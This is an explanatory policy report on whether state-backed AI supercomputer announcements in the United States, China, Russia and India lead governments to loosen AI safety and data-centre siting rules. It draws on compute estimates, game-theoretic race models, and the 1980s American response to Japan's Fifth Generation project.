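# State-backed AI supercomputers and domestic safety rules in the United States, China, Russia and India

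## What is being announced, and how it could affect safety rules

A state-backed AI supercomputer is a large cluster of linked AI chips that a government pays for, owns, orders or formally sponsors. The United States, China, Russia and India all have such programmes dating from 2025 and 2026, including the American Genesis Mission and China's 2 trillion yuan plan for computing. Officials often present them as moves in a race with rival powers. One worry is that a government that fears falling behind might drop domestic legal duties that make AI development, or the building of data centres, safer but slower.

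### The machines and the reasons for building them

Training an AI model takes far more arithmetic than one chip can do in a reasonable time, so engineers split the work across thousands of chips, at one site or several, that exchange intermediate results over a fast network. Most of these chips are GPUs, which were first developed for computer graphics. Their processing capacity is called compute. The same clusters of chips also run finished models for users.

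Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 170 megawatts of power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, according to *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the data-centre directory of Epoch AI, a research group. The site is big by Chinese standards, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

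"Sovereign AI" usually means computing, models or data that a country keeps under its own control. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed projects by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists several reasons governments want it: security, economic growth, culture (models that handle local languages and norms well) and autonomy from American or Chinese suppliers. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, add an argument from market failure: companies chasing profit may neglect uses of AI that benefit the public, and a public programme can also bring some competition to a market that a few firms dominate.

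The government need not own a state-backed supercomputer, and it is often hard to tell how much of a project belongs to the state. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced nine supercomputers at three national laboratories, in partnership with HPE, Nvidia, AMD and Oracle. *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* (Zhang, 2025) pointed out that the announcements left out how much the companies would pay. "State-backed" therefore has to include private projects that a government announces as its own.

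### Why the headline figures mislead

Announcements usually state a supercomputer's capacity in exaflops or GPUs. An exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second, but the unit doesn't specify how precise each operation is. Scientific simulation usually needs double precision, which uses 64 bits per number. AI models can use 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and a chip designed for these shorter numbers can process many more of them per second.

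Two Chinese figures from 2026 show how much reported computing capacity can depend on the measure used. In June LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, took first place on the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of scientific supercomputers, with 2.198 exaflops at double precision. An official at China's industry ministry later put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, according to *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* in Global Times, a state newspaper. The two figures are not comparable because, as Global Times noted, the ministry's does not use the ranking's double-precision measure. The ministry's figure is nominally almost 1,200 times LineShine's and some 130 times the combined performance of all 500 ranked systems, which Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* gives as 19.57 exaflops.

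LineShine's results also vary with numerical precision. In the same month that it ranked first in the world, it came fourth on a mixed-precision test, which is closer to AI work, with 7.92 exaflops. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) attributes the modest gain from mixed precision to the machine's design, which uses general-purpose processors and has no dedicated low-precision accelerators.

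Counting GPUs causes a different error, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. On those figures, the average AI chip in China has about half the power of the average chip elsewhere. The usual correction is to convert all chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. The method still relies on theoretical peak speed, so it overstates the usable power of chips with poor networking or software.

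### How compute divides among the four powers

The latest estimate, which Epoch AI published on October 27, 2026, draws on customs records. It puts about 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is growing, and 何 puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. A Hindi-language explainer on chips and electricity by the news site ABP Live, which also cites 2026 data, puts India's share at about 1.6% but gives no source for the number. None of these estimates lists Russia separately. Its share must fall within the roughly 16% left after the other three countries, which also includes Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and the rest of the world.

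Older figures from Epoch AI are still widely used. In May 2025, it estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of GPU clusters and China had 15%. CNAS used that work when it said the two countries have 90% of the computing power needed for frontier models (the most capable models of their time). The customs data would put their combined share at about 82%, but the methods differ, so the drop may not reflect a real change.

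China's share is the least certain of the large ones. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because so little about them is public. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, and the middle of that range would be about a third of all China's compute. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so the location of chips doesn't reliably show who uses them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026.

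The United States still has far more compute when smuggled and rented chips are included. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, counts them and estimates that China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents. By that estimate, the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

Companies own most of the world's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the private share of the performance of known AI supercomputers rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. Mixed ownership makes up the rest. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch puts Chinese owners in a single category, which makes China's compute harder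 to break down by owner.

In May 2025 the largest government supercomputer, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had less than a quarter of the performance of the largest company cluster, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. AI safety rules therefore mostly bind companies, which have their own reasons for wanting fewer rules.

### Model rules and siting rules

A model rule is a legal duty on those who develop or release AI models, such as testing, reporting or registration. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks and report serious incidents. A siting rule is a legal duty on those who build data centres or their power supply, such as environmental review or the licensing of a reactor. India has many such rules. According to Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*,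 a typical data centre project there can need 30 to 40 approvals and clearances.

A rival country's new supercomputer gives a government an obvious reason to relax siting rules and a less direct one to relax model rules. Siting rules can delay the government's own supercomputer, and a shorter review can let it open earlier. Model rules do not slow construction, but they limit what developers may do with the chips afterwards or add to their costs.

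Loosening either kind of rule can mean repealing, weakening, delaying or declining to adopt it. The last is the hardest to study because there is no text to compare and often no date.

### From a rival's announcement to a looser rule

The race argument is the claim that a domestic rule must yield because a rival power would otherwise get ahead. For a supercomputer abroad to loosen a rule at home by this route, four things have to happen:

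1. A rival announces a machine.
2. Officials see a threat in it.
3. Someone uses the race argument against a particular rule.
4. The legislature, ministry or agency in charge loosens that rule.

The process can fail at every step. First, an announcement may produce little. CNAS warns that its investment totals mix roadmaps and statements of intent with signed contracts and money already spent. Zhang reported that two of the nine American machines of October 2025, the pair for Los Alamos, depended on future appropriations when the laboratory announced them. But a plan can still alarm a rival, so the process sometimes continues even if the machine never opens.

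Officials may also see no threat in a foreign project, or see one that isn't there. Some people view the TOP500 list as a measure of a nation's technological prowess (Fortune, 2026), but experts told Reuters that LineShine's first place on it did not mean China had the fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026). An official who looks only at the ranking will worry more than one who has seen the estimates of total compute. Washington also has little reason to fear a cluster that Nvidia is supplying, and many foreign projects are good business for the United States. More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.

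If officials do become alarmed about a rival, they may not respond by opposing safety rules. They can also ask for more money, build a bigger machine or try to slow the rival down. The US Commerce Department tried to slow China down on November 16, 2026, with a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of compute, roughly 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk. In this case, competition with China led to more regulation, although the rule applies to exporters and not to model developers.

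Finally, the argument may fail to change the rules. Legislators can vote the change down, a court can block it, or local opposition can make it too difficult. Rhodium Group expects concern over land, water and power to pressure Indian states to revise the generous terms they have offered data centres.

If each of the four steps succeeded three times in four, a figure chosen only for illustration, the whole chain would succeed about a third of the time, which is probably too high. But governments announce many supercomputers, so even a low rate per announcement could weaken safety rules over several years.

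An announcement can also be followed by alarm, the race argument and a looser rule, as in the chain above, without having caused the change. A company that has wanted a rule removed for years might learn of a rival's new cluster and cite it in its next letter to the ministry. The sequence would look the same from outside, but the rule might well have been removed anyway.

### Five questions

Telling a rule that changed because of a rival from one that changed for other reasons takes answers to five questions:

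1. What did the governments build, as opposed to announce?
2. Which rule changed?
3. In what order did the announcement and the change come?
4. Who named the rival?
5. What else explains the change?

The race argument can plausibly explain a change to a safety rule only if the supercomputer is relevant to that rule. For instance, a computer for simulating nuclear weapons has little bearing on a duty to test chatbots, so if officials cite the computer when they loosen the duty, they likely have some other motive. The race argument is a much more likely explanation for a waiver that lets a comparable machine open a year sooner.

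When a rule change follows an announcement, the timing is only weak evidence that the announcement caused it, because announcements are so common. CNAS counted more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, and the US Department of Energy announced its nine machines within one week. Whenever a government loosens a rule, a rival has probably announced a project shortly before. Timing is more useful for ruling out a cause. If the rule changed first, the announcement is very unlikely to have caused the change, unless officials knew it was coming.

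When an official cites a rival country to justify loosening a safety rule, that is weak evidence that the rival influenced the decision. A minister who dislikes regulation in general, or who wants to please a large employer, also has good reason to mention China, because national security is easier to defend in public than either motive. Silence is also weak evidence that a rival had no influence, since officials sometimes avoid naming one for diplomatic reasons. A mention is stronger evidence when the speaker gains nothing from the change, points to a particular supercomputer, or defended the rule until that supercomputer appeared.

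The two clues, the order of events and the naming of a rival, make a weaker case together than they might seem to. Anyone looking for a pretext will pick a recent one, so a pretext would produce both clues just as reliably as a real cause would.

The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the search for other explanations. For example, an American state might waive the environmental review for a data centre a month after LineShine's debut, and the governor's press release might mention China. If the developer had been asking for the waiver for two years, and a neighbouring state had just offered one, competition with China would explain very little of the decision. But if the governor had refused the same request twice and agreed only after a briefing on Chinese computing, with nothing else changed, that competition probably did lead to the waiver.

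## Why a rival's progress could lower safety: the formal models

Since 2013, economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of technology races in which a competitor can go faster by being less careful. Each competitor, a company or a state, weighs the value of winning against the chance of a disaster. The models show why a government might loosen a safety rule after a rival's announcement, even if none of its officials are careless or looking for a pretext, and when it would have no reason to loosen the rule.

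### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because their AIs never get used.

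A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen a safety level s, the trailing team has two options:

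- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the trailing team values that success at 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e).
- It can overtake, by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. It then wins, and expects about s − Δ.

A rival gains by overtaking the leader if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore stays ahead only if its safety is at most Δ/e. Lower safety would add risk for no benefit, so the leader chooses exactly Δ/e when its lead, Δ, is below e. If its lead is e or more, it can take every precaution and still win.

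If e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which means a 40% chance of disaster. The trailing team expects a payoff of 0.3 whether it overtakes or not, so it stays behind. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.8, its rival would expect 0.4 from staying behind and 0.5 from overtaking, so the leader would lose. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

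Both teams would gain from a binding deal to take full precautions and let the leader win. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 1, and the other team's from 0.1 to 0.5. States have no court to enforce such a deal. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a pact that can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

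### A supercomputer as news about the lead

Governments have to estimate Δ, and a rival's new supercomputer may change the estimate. If a Chinese machine leads American officials to lower their estimate of their lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the model predicts that they will accept a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.6. In practice, they might shorten the tests that a developer must run before releasing an AI model.

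The cut in safety can be smaller when enmity is higher. At e = 1, the same news lowers safety from 0.3 to 0.1, a smaller fall than at e = 0.5, because more hostile rivals start with less safety to give up. A search for rules that changed after an announcement could therefore miss the effect of the fiercest rivalries, which may have prevented rules from being adopted at all.

In some models of rivalry, news of a foreign supercomputer would not change a country's level of safety. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma. A country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows capability growth, so each country cuts safety to the minimum whatever the other does. The argument that a rival's progress lowers safety requires a model closer to that of Armstrong and colleagues, where the best level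 of safety depends on how close the rival is.

A supercomputer also gives its owner more resources, which can go into safety as well as speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between the two as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but whether it makes a disaster more or less likely depends on the size of the market.

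### Whether it is safer not to know

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more. In their model each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and a high µ means that ability counts for more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
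|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, ability matters a lot (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Moderate enmity, ability matters little (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that can't tell where it stands doesn't know whether cutting corners would help. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are known, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close, which is often more common than both teams being weak. Knowing both capabilities is therefore less safe than knowing only one's own, except in the second row, where it is safer.

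Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up but add luck. The team with the higher score no longer wins for certain. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of winning when m is 10, but only about 52% when m is 1. As m grows without limit, the result of Armstrong and colleagues returns. When m is low, cutting safety buys so little that neither state does much of it.

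In a numerical example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, mainly because a state that can see it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up. They expect m to be low early in a technology's development. In 1939 and 1940, for instance, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing on fission.

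Officials' beliefs about m matter as much as its true value. A minister who thinks the next large cluster will settle the race has a reason to cut safety that a minister who thinks progress is mostly luck does not have. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add risk in this way.

Both of these models describe a race that happens once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate, and they share a risk of disaster whenever the best AI is ahead of that research. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and they can hold each other to a slower pace. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger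 lead before its rival notices. The model is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, an honest announcement of progress could frighten a rival government into cutting corners on safety, but regular, reliable disclosure could make it easier for both sides to slow down.

### Announcements that are bluffs

Government announcements rarely provide the kind of public knowledge these models assume, because governments choose what to reveal and may be describing only a plan.

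Emery-Xu and colleagues give a Cold War example. In October 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, said that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the United States would believe it was far behind and give way. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead, and the United States sped up its missile production. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000.

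The other cases involve real capability. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and set off no race. These episodes were chosen to illustrate a model, so they can't show how often governments react this way. They are also about speed and stockpiles, and none includes a government repealing a domestic safety rule. They are therefore better evidence that announcements cause alarm than that alarm leads governments to loosen safety rules.

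The model of Armstrong and colleagues can be used to calculate how a successful bluff would affect the state that bluffs. Suppose e is 0.5 and the true lead is 0.3, but the trailing state persuades the leader that the lead is only 0.1. The leader then cuts its safety level from 0.6 to 0.2. The trailing state still can't overtake, since it would need a safety level below zero. Its expected payoff falls from 0.3 to 0.1 because a disaster is much more likely. On these assumptions, a state that cared only about the race would never exaggerate. Governments that exaggerate must also want something else, such as prestige, investment or concessions from the rival.

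The exaggeration can also come from inside the leading country, as it did with the Air Force's estimates. *To Regulate or Not*, a paper on whether regulation helps in an AI race, points out that the consequences of believing in a race can make it real, even if none existed before.

### When catching up makes a race safer

The models so far mostly imply that a shrinking lead is bad for safety, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that it can be good for safety. In its model, two states gain knowledge at random over time. In each period, a state can use the technology, wait until it understands the technology better, or use a weaker version that it understands well and that is less likely to cause a disaster.

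The danger comes from a laggard that hates losing and whose crude version of the technology has a decent chance of working, so it gambles instead of waiting. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, and the overall risk falls. A laggard with no hope of winning gives up, and one whose enmity is only moderate, or whose crude version is unlikely to work, waits. If a waiting laggard catches up, the risk rises.

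The model of Stafford and colleagues differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues in what a trailing state can do. In Armstrong's model with known capabilities, the trailing team never wins, so its willingness to cut corners matters only as a threat that keeps the leader's safety low. In Stafford's model, the laggard can use its technology first and cause the disaster itself. An American official applying Stafford's model to a new Chinese supercomputer would need to know the size of the gap, whether China had been about to gamble, and whether the supercomputer made gambling less necessary.

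Another result of their model is that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example with low enmity, both states use their most powerful version at every stage if each use carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, but both hold back if the chance is above about 20%. Reducing the chance from just over 20% to just under 17% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, because both states then go ahead.

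An experiment with human players offers some support for the idea that laggards take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people as rival companies. In each round, players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved the company forward one step. Unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised the risk of losing everything after a win. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

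The rival's conduct was a better predictor of unsafe choices. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. If governments behave similarly, news that a rival has dropped a safety rule might lower safety more than news of its supercomputer. But Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their pre-registered hypotheses had failed, and they caution against reading them as cause and effect.

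### When regulating a race helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found that when racing lowers safety, a binding rule helps only under certain conditions. In their model, developers who skip precautions work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers also copy strategies that are working well for others. Let v be the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one, and p the chance of a setback for a developer that is always unsafe.

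When the prize is large and close, two thresholds matter:

- Developers as a group do better if all are safe when p > 1 − 1/v. If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives v times as fast but survives with probability 1 − p, so safety wins when v(1 − p) is below 1.
- Safe behaviour spreads without any regulation when p > 1 − 1/(3v). This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of sharing it.

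If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk, so a safety rule would reduce developers' gains. Between 33% and 78%, all the developers would be better off if they all worked safely, but competition leads them to cut corners, so regulation helps. Above 78%, the danger is enough to keep them careful without a rule.

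If the prize is far away, however, developers care more about what they earn at each step than about finishing first, and safe strategies do better. Han and colleagues conclude that in some of these conditions a regulator should encourage risk-taking. An official who says that a rival is about to win is therefore also making a claim about which kind of regulation is appropriate.

The finding that rules can do harm has a serious limit. The three zones stay the same when a setback hits every developer in the race, but welfare in the model is the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to everyone else. A government that counted that harm would want regulation at lower values of p.

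### How well the models fit states

Most race models give each side one decision-maker. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research institute RAND, treats its two primary actors, the United States and China, this way. In reality, a legislature or agency sets a minimum level of safety, and companies decide how far above it to go. Removing a rule that requires safety tests therefore makes no difference to a company that would have run them anyway.

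A company's closest rival may be in the same country. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when several teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety depends only on its lead over the second-placed team. If the two best developers are both American, a Chinese supercomputer that lifts a Chinese company from fifth place to third gives neither of them a new reason to reduce safety. It could still alarm a government that sees all American companies as one team. In that case, the pressure to loosen safety rules would probably come from officials, and a company that argues for looser rules by citing the race with China may actually be worried about an American competitor.

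Developers and governments can also rush for reasons other than rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into discounting (benefits count for more if they come sooner), the risk that a developer imposes on others, and the contest with rivals. A rival's announcement mainly affects the contest. A government that wants economic growth before an election might loosen a safety rule even without a rival.

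The leader may also be too far ahead to respond to a rival's progress. Once Δ is greater than e, a modest fall in the lead leaves safety at 1. The United States has so much more AI compute than China that a single Chinese machine might well leave US safety unchanged. But nobody has measured e or knows how to convert compute into the model's units of capability, so the model can predict the direction of a response but not whether a particular supercomputer is large enough to cause one. For countries as far behind as Russia and India, the work of Stafford and colleagues suggests that there is little reason to gamble on winning, so looser rules there probably need another explanation.

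Finally, a rule may barely slow development. A duty to report serious incidents takes some staff time but hardly delays the next model, so repealing it would do almost nothing to improve a country's position in the race. A long testing period causes more delay. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), safety rises with research time, but each extra month adds less than the one before, so shortening a long review reduces safety less than cutting the same amount of time from a short one.

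Siting rules can slow progress a lot, but they don't fully fit the basic models, because a badly sited data centre mostly harms its neighbours rather than the rival country. Stafford and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster mainly hurts the state that causes it, and their main results still held. Their example is the American military's rapid shift from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

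## Earlier supercomputer races, 1981 to 2015

Foreign computers alarmed American officials three times between 1981 and 2015. Japan was the rival in the first two cases and China in the third. Historians can now judge whether the feared lead was real, which is rarely possible for the programmes of 2025 and 2026. Some of the officials in the first case later explained their motives.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

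Japan announced its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in October 1981, according to Warren's *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (1982). The name signified a break with four earlier generations of hardware, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips. The project's sponsor, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), had a reputation for steering Japanese companies into world markets.

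Japan's new computers were supposed to reason through logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. An ordinary program instead lists the steps the machine must carry out. Given a list of parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, a logic program can find all the grandparents. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, considered this kind of inference the core of future computing, as it explained in *Aim of the Project*. It planned to spread the work across many processors and to have a prototype by the end of the project.

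Published dollar figures overstate the budget of the Fifth Generation Computer Project. Multinational Monitor (1984), an American magazine, put it at $450 million and reported that eight computer manufacturers had joined the telephone company NTT in the project. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the investment as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff as around 100 young engineers. That conversion uses 130 yen to the dollar, close to the rate when the project ended. At the early 1980s rate of roughly 240, the same amount would have been about $225 million.

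Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, did much to spread alarm in the United States. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan was about to dominate AI, an American invention. Other computer scientists mocked him as "chicken little", but Congress took him seriously, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the American response. He told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable, and he recommended DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as one of the bodies that could respond to Japan. DARPA had long funded his work, so his warning is weak evidence of a real threat.

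DARPA's leaders were much less worried. Robert Cooper, its director, thought Japan mainly wanted machines that could translate languages. He and Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, went to Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical approach.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Cooper used the Japanese threat anyway when he asked Congress to pay for a large new research programme. Kahn had suggested the programme in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its own, because he thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. Cooper liked the idea. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told Roland and Shiman, and he said he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument.

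Kahn's first proposal, of September 1982, justified the spending by competition with Japan. His second, of May 1983, replaced Japan with the Soviet Union. The executive summary of the published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), mentions neither country and justifies the programme by battlefield needs. All three versions centred on chips, computer design and AI. DARPA probably would not have dropped Japan so easily if it had been the real reason for the programme.

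In the published plan, DARPA requested about $600 million over five years and promised military demonstrations of an autonomous vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help manage battles around an aircraft carrier. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, had complained to Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to Japan and recommended much more than the $50 million that DARPA wanted for the first year. President Reagan signed the programme's funding into law on December 8, 1983.

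Cooper did not believe the race argument himself and used Japan as a pretext, but many in Congress were sincerely alarmed, so the Japanese project probably did affect the budget. Roland and Shiman treat it as one of four causes, along with the technical optimism of Kahn's circle, Reagan's defence build-up, and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. Kahn would have had his idea and Reagan would have raised defence spending without the Japanese project, which most likely made the programme bigger and easier to approve.

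### Whether Japan was ahead

By 1993 DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project even using Ishikawa's conversion. The program never achieved its promised machine intelligence and shifted its effort to fast parallel computers for science. Even so, according to Roland and Shiman, the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade.

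The Japanese project produced sound research but little that anyone could sell. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (June 1992), written as the main project was ending, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for its large gains from parallel processing. Philip Treleaven, another outside evaluator, thought the most valuable part was the planning, which had brought Japan's leading experts together and built a consensus (*Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*). According to a harsher press account reposted by San José State University, the technical path had seemed wise in 1982 but was at odds with the computer industry's direction by 1992.

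Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that Japan wanted to fund basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that competitiveness was never the goal. Their defence needs some caution because they wrote it after critics had attacked the project for its lack of commercial results. If they are right, Americans had misread the project's purpose as well as its progress.

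The feared lead did not exist. As with the missile gap of the 1950s, much of the exaggeration came from within the country that was ahead, and some of the people best placed to correct it stood to gain funding if they kept quiet.

### What the 1984 Act relaxed

American companies responded too. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of Control Data, called a meeting of 18 industry leaders in Orlando, and they formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). It opened in September 1983 with 19 member companies, whose researchers worked together on software, computer architecture, chip packaging and computer-aided design. Members that paid for a line of research got exclusive licences to its patents for three years. *Project START*, an article in a computing journal, describes MCC, Europe's ESPRIT and Britain's Alvey programme as responses to Japan's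 challenge.

Competitors that did joint research risked being sued under antitrust law. The law treats some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their effects ("per se"). It judges others by a "rule of reason", under which a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A private party that won an antitrust case could collect three times its losses. A Commerce Department official told Congress that no major company's lawyers would let its chief executive take that risk for pooled research.

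The *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, which Reagan signed on October 11, 1984, made three changes for joint research and development:

- Courts could no longer treat a joint research venture as illegal per se. They had to apply the rule of reason.
- A venture that notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of its members and aims, normally within 90 days of its founding agreement, would owe only actual damages, with interest and legal costs, if it later lost a case.
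- A defendant that won could recover its legal fees if the claim had been frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith.

If a venture illegally shut out a competitor that lost $10 million, the competitor could win $30 million under the old law. Under the new law, the competitor could win $10 million plus interest and costs if the venture had given notice. Congress applied the same limits to claims under state antitrust laws, so states could not keep triple damages for these ventures.

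The relief was narrow. It gave nobody immunity, and it did not cover companies that exchanged price or cost information beyond what the research required, or that agreed on how to make and market their ordinary products. Congress left out a large part of Reagan's *Statement on Proposed Legislation To Improve Industrial Productivity and Competitiveness* (1983), which had also called for easier antitrust treatment of patent licensing. According to Wright's legal commentary *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* (1986), the bill's sponsors insisted that they were clarifying the law and not revising it.

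### How far Congress had Japan in mind

The Act names no country, and neither did Reagan when he proposed it; he spoke of competition in "world markets". Members of Congress were more direct. Wright quotes Senator Dennis DeConcini, who was concerned that Japanese law let companies do joint research in areas including computers, microelectronics and robots. Representative Henry Hyde named Japan alongside Germany and France. In June 1983 two House subcommittees held hearings on "Japanese Technological Advances and Possible U.S. Responses Using Research Joint Ventures". These are the only hearings listed for the Act in IPMall's *Consolidated Legislative Intellectual Property (CLIP) 1969-1988* with Japan in their title.

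Even when members named Japan, they were mostly objecting to its industrial policy as a whole. MITI could exempt research ventures from Japan's antimonopoly law, and a special law had let Japanese companies pool researchers and money since 1961. The Fifth Generation project was a prominent example of this policy, but the complaint would have made sense without it.

The project is also unlikely to have been the original cause, because the federal government was considering antitrust exemptions for joint research by 1979, two years before Japan's announcement. Supporters of the Act had many other reasons. The United States had lost world market share in seven of ten high-technology sectors between 1965 and 1980, and by 1984 its current-account deficit was over $100 billion a year. The Act was available to steel, car and drug companies as well as computer makers. The House passed its version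 by 417 votes to 0 and the Senate by 97 to 0, which suggests that few members' support depended on the Japanese project.

MCC opened more than a year before the Act passed, which weakens the claim that American companies could not do joint research under the old law. The law may still have kept some companies out. Roland and Shiman cite another writer's view that IBM and AT&T stayed away because the Justice Department had recently investigated them. More than 173 consortia had registered under the new system by 1991, though some would presumably have formed anyway.

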